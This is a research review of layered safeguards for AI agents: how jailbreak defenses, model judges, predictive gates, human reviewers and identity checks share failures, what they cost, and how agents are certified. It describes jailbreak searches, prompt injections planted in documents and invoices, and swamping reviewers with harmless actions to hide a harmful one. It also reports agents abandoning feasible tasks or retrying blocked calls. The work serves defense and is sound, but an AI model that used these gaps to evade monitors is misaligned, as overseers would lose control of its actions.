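Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, measured overlap with an attacker who does adapt. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chat model answer harmful requests that it should refuse. The main target was Vicuna-7B, a small and now old open model, and they surrounded it with seven safeguards:

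- two filters that look for statistically unusual text;
- a guard model that classifies requests and answers as safe or harmful;
- two probes that read the chat model's internal activations, one at an early layer and one in the middle;
- an added instruction that encourages the chat model to refuse;
- a method that makes altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the responses.

For each safeguard, an automated search rewrote 100 harmful requests to find versions that would get past it. Another model then graded whether the chat model's answer was harmful.

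The first version of the study, from August 2026, reported a φ of 0.30 to 0.75 for the 15 pairs it could measure. The revised version, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, replaces those figures because an earlier version had reused the same random numbers in separate searches. If neither of two safeguards affected the search, both faced an identical attack and failed on the same requests. After the correction, φ was 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs without the guard model.

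The revised study provides a baseline for those values, which still look high. The researchers ran the same attack several times against the chat model without safeguards. The correlation between the results of two runs averaged φ = 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this average by more than 0.03, which is less than the 0.09 variation between estimates from different pairs of runs. The safeguards' failures were therefore about as correlated as the results of repeating the attack without safeguards.

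The attack succeeded more easily on some requests than on others. After Alotaibi and colleagues accounted for how often each request succeeded without any safeguard, the average φ fell 71%, from 0.59 to 0.17. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, it fell only 34%, and the comparison between repeated attacks was too unstable to be useful.

Another reason for the overlap is that most of the safeguards did almost nothing against this attack. It succeeded on 74% of attempts against the unprotected model, and on 72% to 75% against each of five of the six safeguards other than the guard model. When the researchers gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts, one text filter and one probe blocked none of them, so the same prompts succeeded against both and their φ was 1.

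The same filter blocked every prompt in a different attack, which added a computer-optimised string of characters to the request. The automated search succeeded on 3% of attempts against the guard model. An attacking language model that reworded the requests succeeded on 19%, although it tried only about one thirtieth as many candidates. An overlap figure for two safeguards therefore applies only to the attack used to measure it.

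Finally, the researchers attacked six safeguards working together, without the guard model. In separate tests, 47% of requests had defeated all six, so the expected success rate for the combination was also 47%. The attack succeeded on 57%, compared with 65% against the strongest of the six alone. Combining the safeguards therefore lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points, less than half the expected 18. None of the four pairs the researchers assembled did better than its stronger member. With the guard model included, the attack succeeded too rarely to show whether the other six added anything.

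Yang cites the original range of 0.30 to 0.75 as similar to the correlations among judges of agent actions. After the correction, that similarity no longer supports either result, though Yang's own measurements don't depend on it. The same kind of baseline would help in interpreting those measurements. If one judge assessed the same actions twice, φ between its two sets of misses could be compared with φ between the misses of two different judges.

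### Nine judges and about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) studied larger groups of judges on a simpler task. Nine models from seven companies read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The main test used 1,000 pairs, each labeled by 100 people, and counted the majority label as correct.

The judges' errors had an average φ of 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of votes, using a formula from survey statistics:

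effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average φ),

where k is the number of judges. For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. If further judges had the same average correlation, even an unlimited number would provide only about 2.6 votes.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8%. If each judge had kept its own error pattern but the judges had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of sentences, the best single judge beat the panel, but an operator would need labelled examples to identify that judge.

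This measure applies to a majority vote, in which five wrong judges can outvote four right ones. Yang's applies to a stack where any layer can block an action, so only the cases that every judge gets wrong matter. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. Applying Yang's formula to those 51 cases and the nine error rates gives about 2.6 equivalent layers. The two results differ slightly, but by either measure, most of the nine judges add little.

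Rewording the instructions left the effective number of votes at about 2.2. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, because their errors became more alike. The effective number was 1.99 on a task where judges chose the better of two answers to a prompt, so the overlap is not limited to judging sentence pairs.

The sentence task is limited because people often disagreed about the answers, and a judge that chose a reasonable minority reading counted as wrong. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, which is a little better but still far below nine. None of the tasks involved agents' actions, where the judges might share more or fewer errors.

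### How much of the overlap comes from hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that two checks can miss the same cases without any shared fault if those cases are hard for both. Estimates of how much of the overlap comes from this shared difficulty differ widely across three of these studies.

| Study | How it measures difficulty | What difficulty explains |
|---|---|---|
| Yang | Whether the other layers miss the action | 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses |
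| Alotaibi and colleagues | How often the attack succeeds without safeguards | 71% of the correlation on Vicuna, 34% on Llama-2 |
| Kohli | How much people disagree about the answer | 13% to 34% of the shortfall in panel accuracy, using ten levels of difficulty |

The percentages describe different quantities, so they can't be ranked precisely. But the choice of difficulty measure clearly matters, because a case can be easy for people and hard for language models. Researchers who measure difficulty by other models' errors may mistake a weakness the models share from training for a property of the case. If they use human disagreement instead, they may overlook cases that only models get wrong.

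Yang's range shows the problem within a single study. Difficulty explained 54% of the excess joint misses when it was measured using the other two judges and reviews counted as catches. Adding the rules to the measure reduced this to 32%, because the rules' misses are a poor guide to what judges find hard.

Yang also tested whether disguised commands, such as encoded ones, caused the shared misses. Pairs of judges missed disguised commands together less often than other harmful actions, which is evidence against that explanation. But there were very few such joint misses, so the result rules out only a strong effect.

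The overlap lets through the same number of harmful actions whatever its cause, but an operator's choice of remedy depends on the cause. If an action is ambiguous because the judges lack a fact, such as who owns a file, giving them that fact may help. If the judges share a weakness from training, adding a check that works differently is more promising than adding a third judge.

### Do judges from different vendors help?

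Yang found little benefit in using models from different companies to judge agent actions, though an operator might expect such models to make different mistakes. Pairs of GPT-5.5 and a Claude model did slightly better than pairs of Claude models, but Yang had no record of the prompt settings or exact version behind the GPT-5.5 verdicts. GPT-5.5 also asked for review more often, which inflated its apparent advantage.

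The DeepSeek judge provides a cleaner comparison because Yang recorded which model gave each answer. On 431 harmful actions, with reviews counted as misses, pairing DeepSeek with each of the other four judges was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers. Pairs of Claude models were worth 1.22 to 1.32 on the full set. Pairing DeepSeek with the rules was worth 1.83, so changing the kind of check made a much larger difference than changing the vendor.

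Kohli found much the same. On the main sentence task, the average φ between two judges from the same company was only 0.05 higher than between two from different companies. On the task of choosing between answers, it was 0.11 higher. The three most similar pairs on the sentence task all paired judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar, with a φ of 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93. The most accurate judges tended to fail on the same hard cases.

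*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides larger-scale evidence from multiple-choice questions, covering 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the three wrong options. This rate of agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when the models came from the same company, and more than 5 points higher when either model's accuracy increased by one standard deviation.

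On a second leaderboard, with 349 openly available models, sharing a company mattered more. It raised agreement by nearly 7 points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by nearly 8. So common origins make errors more alike, but company names are an unreliable guide to which models err alike. On the first leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

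These percentages show how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. When the only choice is whether to block a harmful action, two safety judges that are both wrong always agree. The operator needs to know how often both judges are wrong, and these percentages can't be converted into that joint miss rate.

So far the question has been whether two judges resemble each other. A judge can also resemble the agent it checks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judge models mark answers from 39 other models, without showing the judges the correct answers. They measured similarity by how often two models agreed beyond what their accuracy would predict, taking into account the probability each model gave to every option:

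similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). The bias extended to similar models from other families, so choosing a judge from another vendor reduces the risk only if that judge is less similar to the agent.

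Marking exam answers is different from blocking a payment, but the same bias could make a judge overlook the mistakes it would have made itself. Yang's test can't detect this, because the actions didn't come from agents built on the judges' own models.

Goel et al. and Kim et al. both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The models in both studies are now old, so neither study can show whether the trend has continued. An operator can test current models by giving the candidate judges a set of the agent's known failures and counting how many each judge catches that the others miss.

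## Experiments that add or remove a layer while the agent runs

In Yang's test, each action ended with a verdict, but in a live run the agent may respond to a refusal by fixing the problem, repeating the call, looking for a way around the block or giving up. Researchers can observe these reactions by running the agent with and without a layer.

### What agents do after a refusal

*LEANGUARD* (2026) compared a gate that only refuses calls with one that also explains what is missing, such as a customer's confirmation. Across five models, explanations cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents went on to meet the missing requirement and complete the call for 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

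One of the five models, Qwen3.8-27B, solved fewer tasks with explanations. But in 35 of the 43 tasks it solved only without them, the agent with explanations never received a refusal, so the explanations can't have caused those 35 failures. Live runs of the same agent differ by chance, so an experiment needs many of them to isolate the effect of a layer.

Agents without useful feedback can get stuck. *MENTOR* (2026) describes agents that repeat blocked calls until they use up their budget. One model judge in that study saw only the calls that had gone through, so it often repeated the same explanation. The paper's own gate suggests an exact call that the rules allow.

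Agents can also give up too early. *AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 learned guardrails to a coding agent, and three reviewers classified the guardrails' effect on 300 runs. In 55 runs, the agent lost legitimate work because of the guardrails. The paper says the main remaining problem is that the agent abandons feasible tasks after a guardrail fires.

### Guards that predict consequences

A predictive guard uses a model to predict what a proposed action would lead to before the agent takes it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested such guards on live agents in three settings. Agents worked without predictions, could request a prediction as advice, or had their actions checked by a gate that used predictions. When the gate blocked an action, the agent revised it and the gate checked the new version.

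The researchers used HarnessAudit, here scored from 0 to 100, and IS-Bench, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. The same model took the actions and made the predictions. The table compares runs without predictions to runs with the gate. "Safe success" is the share of household runs that the benchmark confirmed as both successful and safe.

| Agent model | HarnessAudit safety | HarnessAudit task completion | Household safe success | Household task success |
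|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% | 77.6% → 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% | 96.2% → 92.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% | 98.7% → 94.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% | 97.5% → 94.0% |

On HarnessAudit, the gate raised the safety score of all four models. In the household tasks, it clearly helped Gemini and harmed GLM, but its effect on the other two models is less clear. With the gate, Terra's safe success fell slightly across all runs but rose from 29.4% to 31.6% among the runs the researchers could fully evaluate.

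Advice helped less than the gate. On HarnessAudit, it lowered Qwen's safety score by 3.4 points and GLM's by 1.9. Agents changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the mixed results to a gap between prediction and action. Predictors often missed risks, especially those several steps ahead, and agents didn't always use correct predictions properly. Some agents took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of their existing plans.

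In one household run, an agent was about to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor advised switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow that object to be switched off, and the agent then proposed pouring again. The predictor estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, and the gate let the agent pour. The run failed both its safety check and its task goal. A test that scored only the first proposed action would have counted the block as a success for the guard.

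Another experiment replaced the explanations in the agents' feedback with unrelated text. On HarnessAudit, this raised Qwen's safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered its task completion from 82.4 to 71.9. The gate kept its original risk judgements, so blocking still protected the agent, but the agent no longer learned how to continue. For Gemini, the same change lowered both scores, so the explanations seem to have helped that model.

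Reversing the predictions, including the gate's own judgements, left the agents barely able to act, so they broke few rules. Qwen scored 90.1 for safety and 13.7 for task completion, while Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion.

The gate helped less when another company's model made the predictions. With Qwen as the agent, it raised the safety score by 8.3 points when Qwen was also the predictor, compared with 2.7 points when Gemini was the predictor and 3.7 when DeepSeek was. The three predictors also differ in ability, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the same model as agent and predictor.

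### Removing information, authority or verification

Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, removed parts of the software that carries out an agent's proposals. Each task required two, four or six updates to a record, and the software could send each update to server A or B, only one of which was valid at any moment. The server sometimes failed to save an update on the first attempt, but it sent the same acknowledgement whether or not it had saved the change. A second attempt always worked, but repeating an update that had already been saved counted as a violation.

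The complete software could see which server was valid, use either one, and read the record back after each update. Each of the other three conditions removed one of these abilities. Models from three families ran 450 episodes per condition. In 428 of these, the model proposed only valid updates.

| Condition | Completed, of 428 | Completed and verified |
|---|---|---|
| Complete software | 428 | 428 |
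| Cannot see which server is valid | 0 | 0 |
| Can use only server A | 410 | 410 |
| Cannot read the record back | 410 | None could be certified |

In the last condition, the evaluators inspected the true records and found that 410 episodes had succeeded. The software received only acknowledgements, so it couldn't distinguish those 410 from the 18 that had failed. The refund shop would have this problem if its payment tool replied "OK" whether or not it had paid, because the two situations would, in Huang's terms, look alike to the software. The software might then pay the customer twice by repeating the refund, or leave her unpaid by moving on.

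None of the 428 episodes had a rule violation in any condition, because Zhong and Zhu programmed the software to wait, or not to retry, when it lacked information. When they forced it to choose a server without knowing which was valid, it chose the wrong one in half of a balanced set of cases. A missing layer can therefore lead to lost work or rule violations, depending on what the rest of the system does when it lacks information.

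Zhong and Zhu recorded each model's proposals once and reused them in all four conditions, so the agent didn't replan. This isolates the effect of the software but leaves out the model's response to it.

The counts are also not fully consistent. With the complete software, 85 first attempts failed silently, but without read-back, the 18 incomplete episodes contained only 72 updates, too few to account for that many failures. The conditions could use up the pre-set events differently after a retry, which may explain some of the gap. The figure of 410 is therefore less certain than the finding that none could be certified, which follows directly from the identical acknowledgements.

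### Two layers against planted instructions

An earlier experiment, reported in *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), tested two layers separately and together. Both belong to a set of open-source guardrails that Meta uses for its agents. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that looks for typical attack wording in users' messages and tool results. AlignmentCheck uses a larger language model to check whether the agent's reasoning and actions still serve the user's goal.

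The researchers applied both to recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models, using one type of planted instruction.

| Layers | Attack success | Task success without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

Of the attacks that succeeded without protection, PromptGuard let through 7.53 / 17.63, or 43%, and AlignmentCheck let through 16%. If their misses were independent, attack success with both would be

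17.63% × 0.427 × 0.164 = 1.23%.

The measured rate of 1.75% is about 40% higher than it would be if the two layers' misses were independent. PromptGuard caught 57% of the successful attacks overall but only 39% of those that AlignmentCheck missed. The correlation φ between their misses is about 0.16, well below the values Yang found for pairs of model judges. The overlap may be low partly because the two layers read different parts of the run, but a test with other attacks could give a different result.

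These figures come from replaying recordings. A flag at any point counted as stopping the attack, even though a live check might have raised the flag too late. A false alarm counted as a failed task, even though a live agent might have recovered. The experiment therefore measures only the overlap in what the layers detect.

*MAS-Guard* (2026) made a similar comparison for teams of agents. On ASB, a benchmark of attacks on agents, 15.0% of attacks succeeded against a guard that inspects each agent's inputs and tool calls. With only a model-based check of the team's tasks and roles, 36.6% succeeded. The gap was wider for attacks that falsely claim a task is complete: 17.0% succeeded against the guard and 63.2% with only the model-based check.

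One recorded attack shows why the location of a check matters. A document retrieved for a factual question contained instructions for the agent to solve an unrelated maths exercise and put the result in its answer. The local guard blocked the document before the agent read it. Without that guard, the attack reached the model and succeeded despite the check on tasks and roles.

Removing a layer can also have no visible effect because something else stops the attack. *ChannelGuard* (2026) tested five agent models without added defences and found that some safe results came from a filter run by the model's provider, and others from the model itself or from its inconsistent behaviour. An operator who unknowingly relied on such a filter could lose the protection by changing provider. The paper therefore recommends reporting which layer stopped each attack.

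### People as a layer

Many systems pause risky actions until a person approves them. Yang's more lenient count assumed that these reviewers catch everything.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that people and AI systems should check each other because people get tired and overlook familiar hazards, while a model's mistakes have other causes. Radpour objects to a laboratory benchmark that judged models unsafe because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%, Radpour calculates that together they will miss only 6%.

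That figure is a projection that multiplies 20% by 30%, as if the misses were independent. Radpour also cites medical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, which is better evidence that such pairs can help, but warns that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how often people and an AI model get the same items wrong in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including plans for unsafe actions by agents, deceptive model behaviour and factual claims. Groups of three people, deciding by the most common answer, were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors had been independent.

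People still added more than a second model did. On items held back for testing, the correlation (φ) between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. If the misses of Radpour's researcher and assistant had a correlation of 0.41, 13.5% of hazards would get past both of them instead of 6%, which is still less than the 20% that the researcher misses alone.

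The benefit shrank when people had help from AI. When Sonnet's own answer was wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, but groups choosing from Sonnet's suggested answers were right only 20.6% of the time. Help from Gemini, which broke each task into parts and filled in most of them, produced a similar fall. People also recognised fewer unsafe agent plans, and their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% and 84.9% under the two kinds of help.

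Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the drop. They also chose tasks that were difficult for models, so the overlap could differ in everyday approvals. Even so, an operator who shows reviewers a model's verdict before they decide should test whether the reviewers still catch the model's mistakes.

#### Reviewer fatigue

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how people who face many approval requests can start to trust the system too much, approve by reflex and eventually disengage. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models how sending more actions for review could therefore make a system less safe.

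Turan's measurements come from 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult. A guard that combined rules with a language model gave each action a risk score. The guard could catch every dangerous action only by sending nearly every safe one for review as well. Three simulated reviewers, all language models given different personalities, agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. Turan did not measure human fatigue.

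The effect of fatigue comes from an assumed formula. A reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity of C reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%:

reliability after ℓ reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Turan combined this formula with the guard's real scores to calculate how many dangerous actions would get through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
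|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a harmful action among harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions produce 44 reviews. A reviewer who can handle only 25 then misses the harmful action about 40% of the time. If the guard sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts making mistakes.

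These numbers follow from the formula, so they don't show that real reviewers behave this way. The formula leaves out any recovery from rest and assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect. Turan presents the result as a reason to study people. The general warning is plausible, but an operator shouldn't adopt 64% as a target.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that operators test their own reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. Planting errors that the automatic checks had missed would also show how much coverage the reviewer adds. To limit the number of requests to the reviewer, *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) lets the agent correct a rejected call several times before a person is alerted.

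### What each layer costs

The experiments report costs in different ways, so the table can't rank the layers.

| Layer | Change in task success | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 47.7% → 47.0% | 92 milliseconds for each passage of about 350 to 400 words |
| AlignmentCheck | 47.7% → 43.1% | "Significantly higher latency" than PromptGuard |
| Predictive gate on HarnessAudit | Between +0.1 and −8.4 points in completion score | 6.3 times as many tokens |
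| Predictive gate on household tasks | Between 0 and −4.5 points | 3.2 times as many tokens |
| Reading records back in *AI Harness* | 410 → 428 completed episodes | About 5% more update attempts than updates, from retries |
| Guardrails in *AgentGuard* | Lost legitimate work in 55 of 300 runs | 4% more tool calls |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token. A predictive gate that uses six times as many tokens may be worthwhile for large payments but too expensive for every order lookup.

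False alarms explain much of the drop in task completion when guardrails are added. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared guardrails for agents that act in physical settings and found that agents generally completed fewer safe tasks when their guardrails raised more false alarms. Agents completed 63.8% of safe tasks with AgentSpec, the best guardrail on this measure, and 64.8% without any guardrail.

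PromptGuard alone lowers task success by 0.7 percentage points, and AlignmentCheck alone lowers it by 4.6. Together they lower it by 5.1, slightly less than the sum. Adding PromptGuard to an agent that already runs AlignmentCheck would therefore lower task success by about 0.4 points and cut attack success from 2.89% to 1.75%.

Operators can reduce delay by running a slower check only when a fast one finds a problem, as LlamaFirewall's code scanner does. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that the scanner's fast stage settles about 90% of cases, usually in under 70 milliseconds, while the rest can take more than 300. If the fast stage misses insecure code, the slower stage never checks it.

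## Identity checks and certification

Identity checks and certification could both expose failures that checks on an agent's behaviour can't detect. But an operator who mistakes a valid credential or a certificate for evidence of good behaviour may relax the checks that would have stopped a harmful action.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sets out how to verify agents. Six government agencies wrote the guidance, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partners in Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand.

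### Checking one refund

Suppose the shop's refund agent asks the payment tool to return $80 to a customer. If the shop followed the agencies' advice, the check could run like this:

1. The agent presents a credential, such as a digital certificate, and signs a fresh piece of data with its private key. The check verifies both the issuer's signature and the agent's. A copied certificate is useless without the key, and yesterday's signature won't match today's data.
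2. The check looks up the agent in a registry that links each identity to an approved role, and refuses any agent or key that isn't listed. Each agent is its own principal, which means a party with its own identity and permissions. It doesn't borrow an employee's login or share a key with other agents.
3. The check establishes for whom the agent is acting. If a manager authorised the refund agent and that agent passed the job to a sub-agent, the request needs a record of both grants.
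4. The check compares the call with the agent's scope, such as which tools it may use and how much it may refund.
5. It tests whether the credential or any of the grants has expired.
6. It tests whether anyone has revoked the credential early, for instance because the key leaked.
7. It logs the agent, the person behind it, the call and the decision, in a place where the agent can't alter the record.

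The agencies recommend that a central service verify identity and permissions again for every request. In one of their scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on approvals saved at startup. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent, uses the saved approvals to reach account functions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A fresh check would help if it applied a stricter rule to the account functions or if someone had revoked the component's access, but repeating the same check with the same information would give the same result.

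The NCSC published further interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC advises operators to give each agent a distinct identity and short-lived credentials, and to be able to halt an agent immediately. It also advises them to count every key and logged-in session an agent holds when estimating how much damage the agent could do. The NCSC was still preparing formal guidance to replace this advice.

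### What the check catches

| Event at the shop | What the identity check does |
|---|---|
| An unknown program claims to be the refund agent | Refuses, because the program can't produce the agent's signature |
| The marketing agent calls the refund tool | Refuses, because its role doesn't include refunds |
| An agent uses extra permissions granted for a weekend sale on the following Monday | Refuses, because the grant has expired |
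| An accountant finds a refund that nobody can explain | Supplies a log entry naming the agent and the person who authorised it |
| A thief uses the refund agent's real key | Allows refunds within scope until the key expires or someone revokes it |
| The refund agent sends $80 to the wrong customer | Allows the refund |
| A customer's message contains a planted instruction, and the agent pays out $80 | Allows the refund |

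The identity check exists to keep out impostors, so the thief's refund is the only case it clearly missed. Short-lived credentials reduce the damage, since a thief has less time to use a token that expires after 15 minutes than one that lasts a year.

Like the rest of the check, the log depends on each agent having its own key. If five agents share a key, no one can tell from the log which of them made a payment. Responsibility is also hard to trace in long chains of agents, even when each has its own key, because each agent may have made only a small part of a bad decision. The agencies therefore recommend a single audit log covering all exchanges between agents.

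### The right agent, the wrong action

An attacker with a valid identity can exploit an agent's permissions. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives an update agent broad write access to install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group.

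Security engineers call this a confused deputy: someone with few permissions gets a more powerful agent to act for them. The identity check can stop this version if it tests two sets of permissions instead of one:

allow the call only if the agent may make it *and* the person asking may make it.

The insider doesn't have permission to delete logs, so the check would block the request. The rule fails when the instruction comes from something the agent reads. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain an instruction for a finance manager's agent to pay a new account. Both the agent and the manager may well have permission to make payments, so the check would allow this one.

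Identity records can also weaken the checks that rely on them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions, which delays detection. The agencies add that monitoring software usually looks for departures from normal behaviour, so it may overlook an attacker using a familiar identity. If an auditor, an anomaly detector and later agents in the workflow all treat the procurement agent's name as grounds for trust, its compromise is a common cause that weakens all of them.

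The person or business behind an agent is harder to verify than the agent itself. A cryptographic key can prove that a particular program made a request, but not that a customer legally authorised it to sign a contract. In July 2026, a study group of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications standards, set up a group to develop a way to prove that a citizen or business has given an agent legal authority. The group has the support of 54 governments and 48 companies, according to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*.

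### Four kinds of assessment

Certificates and similar assessments differ widely in what the assessor examines and how long the finding lasts.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who pays | How long it lasts | If the model or tools change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's system for managing AI | The organisation | Three years, with annual audits | The certificate continues, and the next audit can examine how the organisation handled the change |
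| FIOR assessment | Version 26.2 of a gateway for agents | FIOR sought the assessment, but the public account names no payer | While a customer uses version 26.2 | A new version of the gateway needs reassessment, but a customer's new model doesn't affect the finding |
| Agent Reliability Profile (proposed) | One deployed agent, including its tools and permissions | The financial institution, at least for the tests it runs itself | A set period, or until a material change | The change can void the Profile, narrow it or require partial retesting |
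| AIUC-1 | The agent or agents a vendor selects, and the controls around them | The vendor | One year between audits, with technical tests every quarter | On the ordinary schedule, the next quarterly test covers the new version |

#### ISO/IEC 42001

The audit has two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Auditors first review the management system's documents and design, then evaluate whether the organisation manages AI risks effectively in practice. Before the audit, the organisation has to decide whether it provides, produces or uses each AI system. An online shop that buys an agent from a supplier would be a user, so its audit would concern how it chooses and supervises the agent rather than how the supplier trained the model.

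The audit might find, for example, that nobody is responsible for withdrawing an agent's credentials. It doesn't assess the agent itself, but good procedures should help the company notice and respond if the agent proves unreliable.

#### The FIOR gateway

FIOR, a UK company, has a gateway that checks agents' identities and controls which calls they can make. Each agent receives a digital certificate tied to the hardware it runs on, so copying the certificate to another machine doesn't copy the identity. The certificate also specifies what the agent may do, how often and when. The gateway blocks calls outside those limits and can revoke a compromised agent everywhere at once.

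NCC Group, a laboratory approved by the NCSC, assessed FIOR's gateway in 2026 using the NCSC's method, in which assessors review evidence from the vendor and grade claims about a product as met, unmet, in doubt or dependent on an assumption. Biometric Update reports that NCC Group graded 72 claims about how FIOR designs, builds, distributes and maintains the gateway. It found none unmet and recorded one doubt, about whether people with disabilities could install and use the gateway securely.

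This is a good result on a narrow question. The method tests whether a product can protect itself against common attacks, not whether every advertised security function works, so the 72 claims don't show how many harmful calls the gateway would block. The NCSC scheme also doesn't count the assessment as a certification.

The assessment did produce information buyers can use. FIOR claims that no data leaves the customer's organisation, but NCC Group's report documents outgoing connections to a server that FIOR runs. The report doesn't specify what those connections carry, so a buyer would need to ask.

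#### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues designed the Profile for banks and other financial institutions and circulated it as a working draft in September 2026. A Profile covers one deployment: a particular model version with its software, tools, credentials, operating environment and responsible owner. They write its scope as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C).

Here D is the deployment, T is how independently the agent works, O is the setting it may work in, A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. The full Profile adds supporting evidence, minimum standards, conditions for validity, and the identity and signature of the issuer. If the agent fails a minimum safety standard, the institution can't issue a Profile, however well the agent performs on average.

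Each part of the scope provides a test that the deployment can fail. A loan agent might gather an applicant's records and fill in the application, but wait for a person's approval before each change to the bank's systems. The claim about its independence fails if the approval logs show that people accept everything by reflex. The claim about its actions fails if its permissions allow a prohibited kind of action, even one it has never taken. The claim about its controls fails if a documented control is missing from the running system. These tests would expose several failures that an audit limited to written policy could miss.

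A Profile has three levels. At Level 1, the institution compiles its own evidence. At Level 2, it tests the deployment in its own environment. At Level 3, an independent assessor runs those tests, so only this level resembles third-party certification. A buyer who asks only whether an agent "has a Profile" might accept a statement the institution made about itself.

Hsu and colleagues also address failures with a common cause. Banks increasingly build many agents on one internal platform; BNY, for example, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents this way. A compromised tool in the shared catalogue, or a credential template that grants too much access, would affect every agent at once without appearing in any of their individual Profiles. They therefore propose giving the platform its own Profile, which limits what any agent built there can do. One breach of that limit disproves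 the claim and voids the Profile of every agent that relies on it.

#### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the AIUC-1 certification for AI agents in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. An accredited auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC tests the agent.

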